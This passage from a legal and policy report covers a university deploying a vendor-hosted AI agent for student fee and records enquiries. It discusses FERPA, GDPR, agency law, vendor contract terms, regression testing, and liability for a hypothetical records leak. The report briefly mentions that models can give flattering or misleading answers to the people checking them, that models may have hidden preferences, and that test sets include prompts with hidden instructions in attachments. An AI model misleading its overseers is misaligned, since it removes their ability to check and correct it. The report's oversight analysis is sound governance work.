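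The processor test is easier to meet because OpenAI is not allowed to use customers' content to develop or improve its services unless they agree. OpenAI (2025) also counts a customer's choices in the product's settings as documented instructions, in data-processing terms that took effect in January 2026.

The standard forms are weaker on describing the data. The EDPB wants the contract to specify the types of personal data in as much detail as possible and to name any sensitive types. OpenAI's form states that the parties do not intend to transfer sensitive data, though a user might include some unexpectedly. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) lists no sensitive types. The university already knows that some applicants will mention an illness, so it would be signing a description it knew to be wrong, though this would probably not make the vendor a controller.

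The general agreement is not enough for student records, because the vendor must not be able to change its data practices on its own. OpenAI (2025) offers schools a separate student-data agreement in which it accepts the role of school official under the customer's direct control. Neither side can amend that agreement without the other's signed consent, which addresses AACRAO's main objection to standard terms.

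That agreement still lets OpenAI use student data as the services agreement permits. For ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for universities, it defines the services agreement as the terms on a web page. The student-data agreement prevails if the two conflict, but OpenAI could argue that they don't, since the student-data agreement itself allows whatever the web page allows. A university should at least find out whether later edits to that page would apply to it.

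### Four changes the vendor might make

Now suppose the university has its negotiated contract, and in October the vendor makes one of four changes without asking.

| Change | Agency law | Employer liability | Data-processor rules | School-official exception | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, same product name | Still met | Still not met | Still met | Still met | More failures on a fixed set of test requests |
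| Some requests go to another model | Still met, if that model receives the university's instructions | Still not met | Still met, unless another company receives the data or keeps them longer | Same as for processors | The model's name in each log entry |
| New sub-processor or longer storage | Still met | Still not met | Probably undone for that use, if the university did not approve it | At risk, especially from longer storage | The vendor's notice; a trial deletion |
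| New tool, on by default | Still met, and covers more acts | Still not met | Undone for data the tool sends to an unapproved company | Undone for those records | A weekly list of active tools and outgoing connections |

The employer liability column never changes, because a vendor that can do any of these things on its own looks even less like an employee.

#### A new model

A new model has less effect on the four tests than any of the other changes, though students would probably notice it most. The university keeps the same rights over the service. Under the GDPR a processor may choose its own software, and FERPA's direct control requirement concerns the records. The exception is where the university had limited the agent's access to records only by a standing instruction. If the new model did not follow that instruction, the university would have no effective limit on the agent's access.

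The update does change how much the university may have to answer for. The agent's authority is still limited to $500, but the new model might promise larger waivers more often or give more students the wrong deadline. OpenAI's notice clause may not help. A model that keeps every old feature but gives worse answers has arguably not reduced the service's functionality, so OpenAI could say it owed no notice.

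#### Rerouting

Rerouting usually has the same legal effect as a new model, with two exceptions. The second model may belong to another company, which then becomes a sub-processor. That model may also have different storage rules. For example, a vendor that had arranged zero retention for another model would lose that protection on every request rerouted to one of Anthropic's Fable-class models.

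Test requests are a poor way to detect whether a vendor is rerouting some requests to another model. Suppose the usual model fails 3% of the time, and the vendor sends 5% of requests to a model that fails 8% of the time. The overall failure rate rises to 3.25%, which is an average of one extra failure in every 400 requests.

#### A new sub-processor or longer storage

An update that changes who receives the data or how long anyone keeps it is much more likely to affect the processor test, because both are essential means. If the vendor decides on its own to keep applicants' emails for a year instead of a month, it is probably a controller for the extra eleven months.

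Anthropic gives customers 15 days to object to a new sub-processor on reasonable privacy or security grounds, and treats those who don't object as having consented. OpenAI gives them 30 days. If the two sides cannot settle an objection, either may end the services that depend on the sub-processor, so objecting mainly gives the customer a way to leave.

The model company sends such a notice to its own customer, here the vendor. If Anthropic gave notice on 18 December, the 15 days would end on 2 January. If the vendor told the university only after the winter break, it would be too late for the vendor to object on the university's behalf. OpenAI may announce the change in a blog post, and it emails only customers who subscribe. This seems to conflict with the EDPB's view that a processor must actively point out each new company. The EDPB also expects a processor to get the customer's approval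 before changing its security measures, but Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to update theirs.

FERPA is less strict about new subcontractors. OpenAI's student-data agreement requires subcontractors to protect the data as strictly as OpenAI does, but does not require OpenAI to tell schools who they are. In model terms revised in 2016, the U.S. Department of Education recommends that providers name their subcontractors on request, and warns schools about clauses that allow sharing without notice. The Department presents this as best practice, so a missing notice would not by itself end direct control. Longer storage is more serious, because it concerns how the vendor maintains the records. The university can check for this by repeating the trial deletion of a test student's records and then requesting a copy.

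#### A new tool

OpenAI's "dots" are agents that can act, communicate and buy things on a user's behalf. According to Releasebot's *ChatGPT Enterprise/EDU Updates & Release Notes*, administrators of business, university and healthcare workspaces could opt out before 18 November 2026, when dots became available by default. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the customer is responsible for what dots do and for overseeing them. Enabling an outside app counts as the customer's instruction to send it relevant data, and OpenAI takes no responsibility for the data once an outside company has it.

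Suppose the university's vendor switches on a tool that offers students payment plans through an outside finance company. The vendor is still the university's legal agent, but more of its actions may now bind the university, because students who see the plans on the university's own page could reasonably believe that the university approved them.

The tool is a bigger problem under the data rules. The EDPB expects a controller to actively approve how the processing works, and a university that never noticed a new default has not done that, so the vendor has exceeded its instructions. But if the university ignored several weeks' warning, a regulator might well conclude that it had accepted the tool. No FERPA exception would cover sending those records to the finance company, whether or not the university knew about the tool.

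The keys in the control inventory limit some tools. A tool that needs access to the fee ledger cannot work until the university issues a key for it. The dangerous tools are those that can use access the agent already has, such as email, or that send text to an outside website.

A university can also approve tools one at a time. Washington University in St. Louis allows student records covered by FERPA in its ChatGPT Edu workspace but not in Codex, the coding agent available through the same subscription. Since May 2026, OpenAI has let people who build agents in these workspaces restrict what an agent may do in each connected app. Preview features need particular caution, because OpenAI may change them without notice and does not apply the same security measures to them as to its other features.

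### Checking 200 requests before and after an update

To find out whether an update has changed the agent's behaviour, the university can write 200 test requests in August and keep them unchanged. They should include ordinary questions about fees, demands for a $600 waiver, attempts to get a classmate's transcript, and attachments with instructions hidden in the text. Staff decide beforehand what counts as a failure for each request, and run the set on a test copy with invented students.

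Suppose the agent fails 6 requests (3%) in August and 16 (8%) after the October update. Four requests fail both times, 2 only in August and 12 only in October.

Of the 14 requests whose results changed, 12 got worse. If the update had made no difference, each of the 14 would have been as likely to improve as to get worse. A fair coin tossed 14 times splits 12 to 2, or more unevenly, about 1.3% of the time (this comparison is called McNemar's test). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the university has good reason to ask the vendor what it changed.

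The size of the change is much less certain. The failure rate rose by 5 percentage points in the sample, but the true increase could plausibly be from about 1.4 to 8.6 points. At 20,000 requests a month, that would be between about 280 and 1,720 extra failures. This range assumes that real requests resemble the test set, which deliberately includes many hard cases, so the real number of extra failures is probably lower.

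The check also doesn't establish why results changed. The vendor may have replaced the model or edited its hidden instructions, or the university may have changed its own fee policy and forgotten to update the expected answers. If the vendor still has the August version, the university should ask to run both versions on the same day. It should also run the set twice in August to learn how many results change when nobody has altered anything. If it repeats the check every week and investigates any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, it can expect up to two or three false alarms a year.

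A test of 200 requests can easily miss rare failures. An agent that passes all 200 could still have a failure rate of about 1.5%, or 300 failures a month. If it sends out the wrong transcript once in every 1,000 requests, that is 20 transcripts a month, and a 200-request test would miss the problem about 82% of the time. The university would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. But a single breach can be enough to prove that a safeguard is broken. If one test student obtains another's transcript, the credential does not work as intended.

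A higher failure rate does not by itself change the answer to any of the four tests, and a new sub-processor could also leave every answer unchanged. So the check is best at finding the change that matters least to the vendor's legal status. That change still affects the university's own position, because regulators can fine a controller for negligence. A university that saw failures more than double in October and left the agent running would struggle to argue in December that it had been careful.

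### Running a fixed model on the university's own servers

The university could rule out all four changes by running the agent itself. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and university staff could install one of these open-weight models on the university's servers and connect it to the student records. The model would then stay the same until the university replaced it, and staff could run the 200 requests before students used the new version.

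Both data rules become simpler because no outside company receives the records. The university has no processor to instruct and no contractor that must qualify as a school official, and the model company no longer keeps 30-day safety copies. The EDPB generally treats employees as people acting under the controller's authority, not as processors. The university must still limit what the agent can open, because it may not give its own staff or systems more access than they need.

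This works only if the servers are the university's own. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company that only stores a customer's encrypted data is still a processor. If the university rents cloud servers, or pays a firm to maintain the agent remotely, it again has to write instructions for a contractor and check that they are followed.

Under agency law, the university no longer has a vendor acting as its legal agent, and the company that published the weights does not take the vendor's place. Chang argues that in hiring, liability then falls on the deployer. The same should hold for student services. The agent's emails would still count as the university's own. The university would not have to worry about a vendor taking a secret commission from a lender, but the model itself could still have hidden preferences.

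The university was probably not vicariously liable when the vendor's engineer left a folder of student emails open to the internet, but it almost certainly would be if its own engineer did the same. It would also be the only controller, with no processor to share the cost of an applicant's claim.

Owning the servers does not ensure that a model follows instructions, either, as the experiments by Shapira and colleagues showed. Without vendor updates, a model keeps its faults until somebody at the university finds and fixes them.

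A university with a capable security team might reasonably accept all this to get clear answers under FERPA and the GDPR. A small college with two IT staff would probably make its students' records less safe by doing the same, even though it would have more control over them on paper.

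## Writing a contract that gives the deployer the control each test requires

A university that leaves the agent on a vendor's servers has to get much of its control from the contract. But the law firm FKKS pointed out in June 2026 that an agreement between a business and its vendor about who is responsible does not bind consumers or regulators.

Most of the ten clauses below help the university meet a test if it uses the rights they give it. The last two only divide losses between the university and the vendor.

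| Clause | Test it helps to meet | What the university must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Documented instructions | Data-processor rules; agency law, if the university can change them during the work | Keep every version, and send changes to the vendor as well as to the agent |
| Limits on data use and training | Both data rules | Ask for proof of the vendor's settings, and again after each update |
| Notice and approval of changes | Both data rules | Name someone to read the notices and run the 200 test requests |
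| Pinned version | None directly, but earlier test results stay useful for longer | Record the retirement date and book time to test a replacement |
| Objection to sub-processors | Both data rules | Keep the list up to date and answer in time, even during holidays |
| Logs and audit | Both data rules, and evidence for all four tests | Read a sample every month |
| Suspension | Agency law, to a small extent | Practise shutting the agent off, with staff ready to take over |
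| Return and deletion of data | Both data rules | Delete a test student's records, then ask for a copy |
| Indemnity | None | Tell the vendor about claims promptly |
| Liability cap | None | Compare it with the university's own insurance |

### Instructions and training

The EDPB wants a processing agreement to do more than restate the GDPR. If the contract only obliges the vendor to "act on documented instructions", nobody can tell from it what the instructions are. The university could put something like this in an annex:

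> The service may open a logged-in person's fee and enrolment records, or their application, but only to answer that person. It may not open disciplinary or health files. The university may change these instructions by email, and the vendor will apply each change within one business day.

The last sentence also lets the university give instructions during the work, which helps to establish agency.

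The annex should also list the required settings. OpenAI makes its customers responsible for choices such as how long OpenAI keeps their data, so a default that nobody checked can count as the customer's decision. If the vendor rents its model from OpenAI, the vendor is the customer, so the university should ask the vendor for a dated record of the settings.

PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* reports advice on training from Juanita DeLoach, a lawyer at Barnes and Thornburg. She recommends that customers define training data, restrict how their prompts and outputs are used to train models that serve other clients, and settle who owns the patterns a model derives from their data.

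A vendor that uses Anthropic's models could also undo the university's ban on training with one setting in its own account. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit Anthropic from training on business customers' content, but its *Service Specific Terms* let a customer switch on "Development Partner Mode", after which Anthropic may train on whatever that customer submits. The clause should therefore forbid the vendor to train on the data itself or to opt in to anyone else's training.

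### Changes to the service

The university needs a veto only over changes to what the vendor does with the data and over new tools, which should stay off until the university turns them on. Requiring its approval for every change would delay security fixes, and few vendors with many customers would agree to it. For a new model or new hidden instructions, 30 days' notice and access to both versions would let staff run their tests. For an urgent security fix, same-day notice is enough.

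The vendor can't promise more than its suppliers allow. Anthropic can put new commercial terms into effect 30 days after posting them, or immediately if the law has changed, so a vendor that promised 60 days' notice of any change might be unable to give it. The vendor could keep a promise to pass on each notice within two business days and to stop sending records if the university objects. The same promise works for new sub-processors, because Anthropic allows 15 days for objections, counted from its notice to the vendor.

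The contract should also name the permitted models, because Anthropic can retain and review what customers send to any model it designates a "Covered Model", even if it promised them zero retention.

A pinning clause should cover the dated model version, the vendor's hidden instructions and the vendor's list of tools. It should also require the agent to stop when the model company retires that version, and to remain stopped until the university approves a replacement.

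### Logs, audits and ending the service

Anthropic lets customers audit it at their own expense once every 12 months, or more often if there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator requires it. Both sides must first agree on the scope and date. OpenAI also limits customers to one audit a year at their own expense, and may offer a summary of its existing audit reports instead where the law permits.

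An annual audit is a reasonable way to check a company's security, but the university also needs to know which records the agent opened on a given day. The contract should therefore entitle the university to a monthly log of each request, showing the records opened, tools used, model version and any human approval. It should also set a date for deleting the logs.

Anthropic promises to report a security breach to its customer within 48 hours of becoming aware of it, while OpenAI promises to do so "without undue delay". In both cases the customer is the vendor, so the university needs its own deadline for the vendor to pass on the report. If that deadline were 24 hours, the university would hear about a breach within three days of Anthropic becoming aware of it.

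Suspension clauses usually protect the vendor. Anthropic may suspend a customer over a security risk, a breach of its rules, or if serving that customer would materially raise Anthropic's costs. It accepts no liability for the consequences. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement limits suspension to legal requirements, breaches and security emergencies, and OpenAI agrees to try to keep any suspension narrow. The university needs its own right to stop the whole agent or a single tool immediately, without giving a reason. It also needs access to its records during any suspension, because students can still ask to see them.

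Anthropic deletes a customer's data within 30 days of the end of the agreement, with exceptions for legal duties, disputes and combating harmful use. If the university leaves the vendor, the vendor's own agreement with Anthropic continues, so the university's departure doesn't start the 30-day period. The university's contract should therefore require the vendor to have the university's data deleted at every supplier. The vendor can do this at Anthropic because, under the commercial terms, Anthropic destroys customer content on request, apart from backups and copies that the law requires it to keep.

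### Responsibility, indemnities and caps

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from stated claims, and a cap limits how much one party can owe the other. Anthropic and OpenAI offer business customers similar protection.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Commercial terms, June 2025; data-processing addendum, February 2025 | Services agreement, May 2025 version; data-processing addendum, January 2026; service terms, November 2026 |
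| Instructions | The agreement and the customer's documented instructions | The agreement and the customer's settings |
| Changes | May change the terms on 30 days' notice | May update the service; must give notice if it materially reduces what the service can do |
| The customer is responsible for | All activity under its account | All activity under its account, including what agents do on its behalf |
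| The company indemnifies against | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims |
| The customer indemnifies against | Claims about its inputs, or about uses that break certain rules | Claims about its content, its own applications, or uses that break the agreement |
| Cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities | The same, but also with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
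| Preview features | No indemnity; liability of $1,000 at most | No indemnity and no liability |

ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* gives 17 June 2025 as the effective date of Anthropic's terms. ConductAtlas (2026) records that a new OpenAI services agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, and its automated summary of the agreement describes the same 12-month cap.

Neither company's indemnity would cover a claim over a misdirected transcript or a wrong deadline, because such a claim would not concern intellectual property. The university should ask its vendor for an indemnity against claims caused by the vendor's security failures, hidden instructions, unapproved changes and unauthorised use of data, and for a higher cap on those claims.

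The terms for coding agents are no more generous. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents for nine coding tools. Cursor's terms of 13 January 2026 require users to indemnify its maker against claims arising from unauthorised use, breaches of law or the content they submit. Replit's terms of 8 August 2025 go further, requiring customers to cover any loss Replit suffers because of their use of the platform. Treude observes that such terms treat whatever an agent does as an extension of what the user intended, however much the agent decided for itself.

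The university should also be careful to promise only supervision it can keep up. OpenAI's terms for agents require customers to provide oversight suited to the task, including "reviewing actions and communications", and FKKS expects vendors to make human oversight a condition of their contracts. Reading 20,000 emails a month at one minute each would take 333 hours, or roughly two full-time clerks, so the university would do better to promise something specific, such as approving every waiver and reading 200 randomly chosen emails a month.

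### Studies of AI contracts

The largest count comes from Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report*. The company, which publishes free standard contracts, analysed 16,140 signed agreements sent by 2,223 companies. The agreements included cloud software contracts, non-disclosure agreements and design-partner agreements. In the cloud contracts, bans on AI training rose from under 1% in 2024 to 14% in the year to June 2026. One in five now has negotiated wording about AI, up from under 4%. Liability caps have changed less. The general cap is still one times the fees in 96% of the contracts, and only 3.8% had a higher cap for privacy and security breaches.

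Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, reports less encouraging figures from TermScout, a company that rates contracts.

| Term | AI vendors | Software vendors generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Claims rights to use data beyond providing the service | 92% | 63% |

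Mack does not say how many AI contracts these percentages are based on. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* says the market has no settled benchmark for AI clauses yet.

TermScout's 92% figure covers any use of data beyond providing the service, whereas Common Paper found wording that gave the vendor training rights in only about 3% of contracts. The 3% probably understates how often vendors may train on customers' data, because Common Paper's standard AI clause already permits training on aggregated data without identifying details, so a vendor that keeps the clause may not need to add anything.

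Consumer terms are harsher. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) studied the terms of 86 widely available tools. The overwhelming majority let the provider change the terms at any time, and nearly all required users to indemnify the provider. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane, 2026) examined six services from an EU consumer's point of view and found that all six disclaimed any assurance of quality, even to paying users. A member of staff who signs up for a personal account to help with student enquiries would be accepting terms like these.

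### Controlling the data without controlling the work

The two data rules are mostly about records, so a contract can be strict about those without directing the vendor's staff.

| Concern | Clause that controls the data | Clause that controls the vendor's work |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Only trained staff bound by confidentiality may open records | The university approves each engineer and can have one removed |
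| Security | The vendor encrypts records and reports breaches within 24 hours | The vendor configures its servers as the university's IT director instructs |
| Updates | No new version reads records until the university has tested it | The university decides how the vendor builds and tests each version |
| Audit | The university may inspect logs and proof of deletion | The university supervises the vendor's support team |

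With the clauses in the middle column, the university could meet both data rules while the vendor remained an independent contractor, though the vendor would probably still be the university's legal agent.

If a template puts the vendor "under the university's direct control" without limiting this to student records, the university has claimed more control than FERPA requires. A student suing over an engineer's carelessness could quote that sentence as evidence of employment, and a later independent-contractor clause might not outweigh it.

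Even a carefully drafted contract cannot fully separate the two kinds of control, because an instruction such as "check the ledger before quoting a balance" governs both the use of a record and how the agent answers. This overlap adds little risk, since the university would probably be responsible for its own bad instructions anyway.

A clause denying any agency relationship can also hurt the university. If a court gave it weight, the university might lose its right to the loyalty that a legal agent owes. The contract should therefore expressly ban commissions from lenders and other outside companies.

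Finally, vendors can argue that customers should pay because they have control. Common Paper found new clauses that make customers responsible for an AI system's outputs on the grounds that customers control how the system behaves. Business Law Today (2024) argues that vendors should instead indemnify customers, because customers usually control only their own use of the system and the data they put in.

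Each argument is right about part of the system, so the parties could attach the control inventory to the contract and make each side responsible for what it alone can change. They would still have to negotiate who is responsible for problems both sides contributed to, such as when a new model follows an old instruction incorrectly.

### Options for a deployer that cannot negotiate

A small college may be unable to get any of these clauses changed, and the EDPB does not accept weak bargaining power as an excuse for unlawful terms. The college should start with what vendors already offer. Business terms are often much better than consumer terms. OpenAI's consumer terms of January 2026, which Treude quotes, let the company use content to develop and improve its services, while its business agreement requires the customer's explicit consent. OpenAI also has its separate student-data agreement.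 Anthropic offers to email customers when it updates its business terms, so a college without a lawyer can at least find out about changes.

It is also worth asking the vendor to change its terms. AACRAO suggests a policy requiring any vendor with access to student records to sign a FERPA agreement, and recommends explaining to vendors that a contract protects them from accidental violations. Common Paper's figures show that some customers get AI terms changed, but not how many of those customers were small. Vendors also write different terms for different groups, as Anthropic does for US government buyers and schools, so several colleges asking together might get further than one.

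If the vendor still refuses, the college can look for another product or give the agent less to do. An agent that answers only from the published fee policy does not need to open student records, send email or waive fees. Students and applicants will type personal details into it, so the data rules still apply, but far less can go wrong.

The college could also have a clerk approve every reply. At two minutes each, 1,000 requests a month would take about 33 hours. A careful clerk can catch a false promise or the wrong attachment. But approval doesn't control how the vendor uses the data, because the vendor already has the student's record by the time the clerk sees the draft.

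So the college should not deploy the agent if it needs student records, the vendor does not need the college's consent to change how the records are used, and no other product has better terms. A searchable page of fee rules would answer many of the same questions.

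## Working out who pays when the agent causes harm

Suppose the university has its negotiated contract, and in October the vendor releases an unannounced update. The new version temporarily stores recently opened records and sometimes picks the wrong one. Over nine days the agent emails the fee records of 1,200 students to other students. The narrow credential doesn't prevent this, because the agent opened each record for the right student before the vendor's software sent it to the wrong one.

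The university spends $180,000 investigating the leak and telling students about it, and $420,000 settling their claims at $350 each. The contract caps the vendor's liability at $120,000, a year's fees. How much of the $600,000 the university can recover depends on who was at fault and what the contract says about it.

### The order of questions

1. Who suffered harm, and what kind? Lost money, distress, illness and deleted files can each lead to a different claim.
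2. Which act caused it? Look for a particular email, credential, instruction or update.
3. Who could have prevented it? The control inventory lists who could change or stop each part.
4. What can each injured person claim, and from whom?
5. How much can whoever pays them recover from the others?

The contract comes last because it binds only the university and the vendor. But some contract deadlines start at once, so the university should notify the vendor of the claims on the first day. It should also stop the scheduled deletion of its own logs and ask the vendor in writing to do the same.

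In the example, only the vendor could have prevented the first wrong email, but the university could have stopped most of the later ones. The agent handled about 6,000 requests in those nine days, and roughly one email in five carried somebody else's record. The university had planned to read 200 random emails a month, or about seven a day. One day's sample had a 79% chance of including at least one mistake, and two days' samples had a 96% chance. A clerk who read the sample daily would almost certainly have caught the fault by the end of the second day, after about 270 disclosures. But the staff saved the reading for the end of the month, and the agent exposed the records of about 930 more students.

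| Route | Against the university | Against the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | For careless permissions or monitoring | For careless design, testing or security |
| Vicarious liability | Unlikely for the vendor's engineering | For its own employees' mistakes |
| Product liability | Possible in the EU if the university presents itself as the maker | Possible, but only for some kinds of harm |
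| Statute | GDPR claims by EU applicants; students cannot sue under FERPA | GDPR claims if it broke a processor's duties or the university's instructions |

### The deployer's own negligence

To win a negligence claim, a student has to prove that the university owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her damage. She does not have to prove anything about the university's relationship with the vendor, because the claim concerns the university's own conduct. A floor analysis of the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) summarises California's version of the rule as making people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property.

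Judge Learned Hand's test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it could be expected to prevent. Omitting the precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is its cost, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose giving the agent a narrower credential takes $5,000 of staff time and cuts the yearly chance of a $600,000 leak from 6% to 1%. This prevents an expected loss of $30,000, so a university that skipped it would look careless. Paying clerks $30 an hour to read every email would cost about $120,000 a year but prevent an expected loss of at most $36,000. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody knows the true probabilities, but the test helps explain why a claimant's lawyer will look for cheap precautions that the deployer skipped.

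Limiting an agent's permissions is usually the easiest safeguard. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, gives the example of a sales team that lets an agent edit its customer database and asks it to merge duplicate records. The agent mistakes two customers for the same person and erases one customer's history. The developer may be responsible for the faulty merging, but the team granted access without a review step and never tested the instruction. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, similarly argues that calling the agent "rogue" in the PocketOS deletion does not explain how it got the power to cause the harm.

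A deployer must also take reasonable care in supervising the agent, and Gabison and Xian say the level of care required depends on the context. They warn that a deployer can monitor an agent only if its design lets people see and understand what it is doing, and that models sometimes give flattering or misleading answers to the people checking them. The university could hardly be negligent for failing to inspect a cache on the vendor's servers. But the emails passed through the university's own mail server, where anyone on its staff could have read them.

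The university might reply that nobody could foresee this particular fault, but it would be hard for it to deny that some update was likely to go wrong eventually. Yao cites the law professor Anat Lior's argument that AI failures are foreseeable as a class even when a specific failure is not. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care, but not that it settles how to divide the blame among several parties.

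The standard of care is also likely to rise. In PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the law firm FKKS warns that conduct considered reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards become firmer.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule, passed as AB 316, is now *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Public.Law). It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system, so it would apply to both the university and the vendor if students sued them in California.

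The university could not argue that the agent chose by itself to send the records. It could still argue that the leak would have happened whatever the university did, that no reasonable university would have expected the leak, or that the vendor was more at fault. Amendments to the bill on 2 September 2025 clarified these remaining defences.

Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The statute does not make anyone liable, so a student would still have to prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants may also argue that the model's behaviour was unforeseeable, and courts will have to distinguish that defence from the forbidden one, which can sound very similar. A judge would probably want to know what the defendant had done to find out how the model behaved.

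### Product liability in the United States

A product's maker can be liable for a defect even if the maker was careful. Gabison and Xian list three kinds of defect under US law: defects in design, manufacture, and instructions or warnings. In design cases, courts may compare the product with safer alternatives, which makes the test similar to the one for negligence.

The category of manufacturing defects is an awkward fit for software. The usual example is a single bottle that leaves the factory cracked, whereas every customer gets an identical copy of a model. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect so that courts could use the existing category.

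Students whose fee records leaked would face two more obstacles in a product-liability claim. First, software is partly a product and partly a service, and harm caused by a service usually leads to a negligence claim instead. Gabison and Xian think AI agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. Second, US product liability mainly compensates people for injury and property damage, and these students suffered neither. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on product-liability and negligence grounds, according to PYMNTS, so courts may soon say more about how far product liability extends.

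### The EU's new rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 law on defective products with one that expressly covers software. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces a recital under which providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

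The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to pass the necessary laws. A directive is addressed to states, so an applicant in Berlin would bring her claim under the German law that implements it. A deployer should check the law in each country where it recruits, partly because states can choose whether manufacturers keep the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time.

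The 1985 law still applies to older products. The university's agent went live before December, so it may stay under the old rules for now. It is unclear whether a major update would bring it under the new ones. The Directive restarts one deadline for claims when somebody substantially modifies a product, which suggests that a major update might, but the article on start dates does not mention updates.

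#### Updates within the manufacturer's control

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. An AI vendor could otherwise use this defence by showing that the August version worked and that the problem appeared in October. Article 11(2) removes the defence if the defect comes from software, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as that cause was within the manufacturer's control.

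Under the definition of control, a manufacturer has control if it supplies an update, consents to someone else supplying it, or merely has the ability to supply updates. In agency law, likewise, a right of control counts even if nobody uses it. A vendor that hosts the agent and can change it overnight would find it very hard to argue that an update was outside its control.

When a court assesses whether a product was safe enough, it also considers when the product left the manufacturer's control. A hosted agent may stay under the vendor's control until someone switches it off, whereas a toaster leaves its maker's control when the shop receives it.

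| What happens after launch | Can the vendor say the defect came later? |
|---|---|
| The vendor's own update introduces a fault | No |
| The model company replaces the model with the vendor's consent | No, and the model company may also be liable if its model was defective |
| The vendor never supplies a safety fix that it could have supplied | No |
| The university adds a plug-in that the vendor did not authorise | Possibly, and the university may become a manufacturer if the change is substantial |

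The university could also count as a manufacturer if it presented itself as the agent's maker by putting its own name on the agent. Naming the vendor on the page where students type their questions would reduce that risk. A university that developed its own agent around an open-weight model could be a manufacturer too, because the definition includes those who develop a product for their own use.

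#### The harm the Directive covers

The Directive would help very few of the students in the example even if it applied to them. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. It does not cover disclosure itself, so a student who was only embarrassed by the leak would have no claim, though one who developed a diagnosed anxiety disorder might. It also would not cover money a student lost because the agent gave her the wrong deadline. An applicant might well have a claim if the agent deleted the only copy of her personal photographs, but PocketOS would have none for its lost database, which was for business.

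For harm that does qualify, the rules favour the injured person in several ways:

- **Evidence:** a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor fails to comply. The vendor can try to rebut the presumption.
- **Complexity:** if the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.
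- **Several companies at fault:** she can claim the full amount from any of the companies liable under the Directive.
- **Other people's mistakes:** the vendor cannot reduce what it owes her by pointing to the university's poor monitoring.
- **Contracts:** a liability cap has no effect on her claim.

She generally has three years to sue from when she learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

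### Duties set by statute

The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on deployers. Hennis explains that under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As first adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but the EU has been revising that timetable. A deployer should therefore check the current date in the latest consolidated text, such as the one of 27 July 2026 that Hennis links to.

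An agent that answers questions about fees is probably not high-risk, but one that helps decide who gets a place at a university is. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's much heavier duties. An admissions officer who started asking the agent to rank applicants could therefore bring those duties on the university, even if it bought and installed nothing new.

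Breaching the Act does not automatically entitle anyone to compensation, but it could help a claim under the Product Liability Directive, because courts must presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

US states have their own laws on notifying people of data breaches. These laws mostly cover details such as Social Security numbers, so a leak of fee records without such details might not trigger them.

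Agents that use other companies' websites raise a separate problem under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. PYMNTS reports that in March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to users' Amazon accounts. The users had asked the agent to log in, but Amazon had not authorised it. The case was before the Ninth Circuit in June. If the decision stands, a student's permission might not be enough for the university's agent to log in to her lender's website.

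The hacking law also requires intent. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm that such laws are poorly equipped for autonomous agents, even though the agents' creators remain connected to what the agents do. If an agent broke into a system that nobody had told it to enter, a prosecutor might find no person who intended the break-in. The system's owner could still sue for negligence.

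### Recent official positions and rulings

On 25 September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to describing AI agents as independent actors. He compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do. According to Hennis, Ferguson added that companies had described systems acting beyond human control, but that their audit trails later showed the systems following people's instructions.

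This view does not settle who should pay when two organisations instruct the agent. The university writes the standing instructions, and the vendor adds its own hidden instructions. Hennis notes that Reuters understood the remarks to be about developers, but argues that the same logic often applies to the deployer's own team. In the example, a fault in the cache caused the leak, not an instruction from either party.

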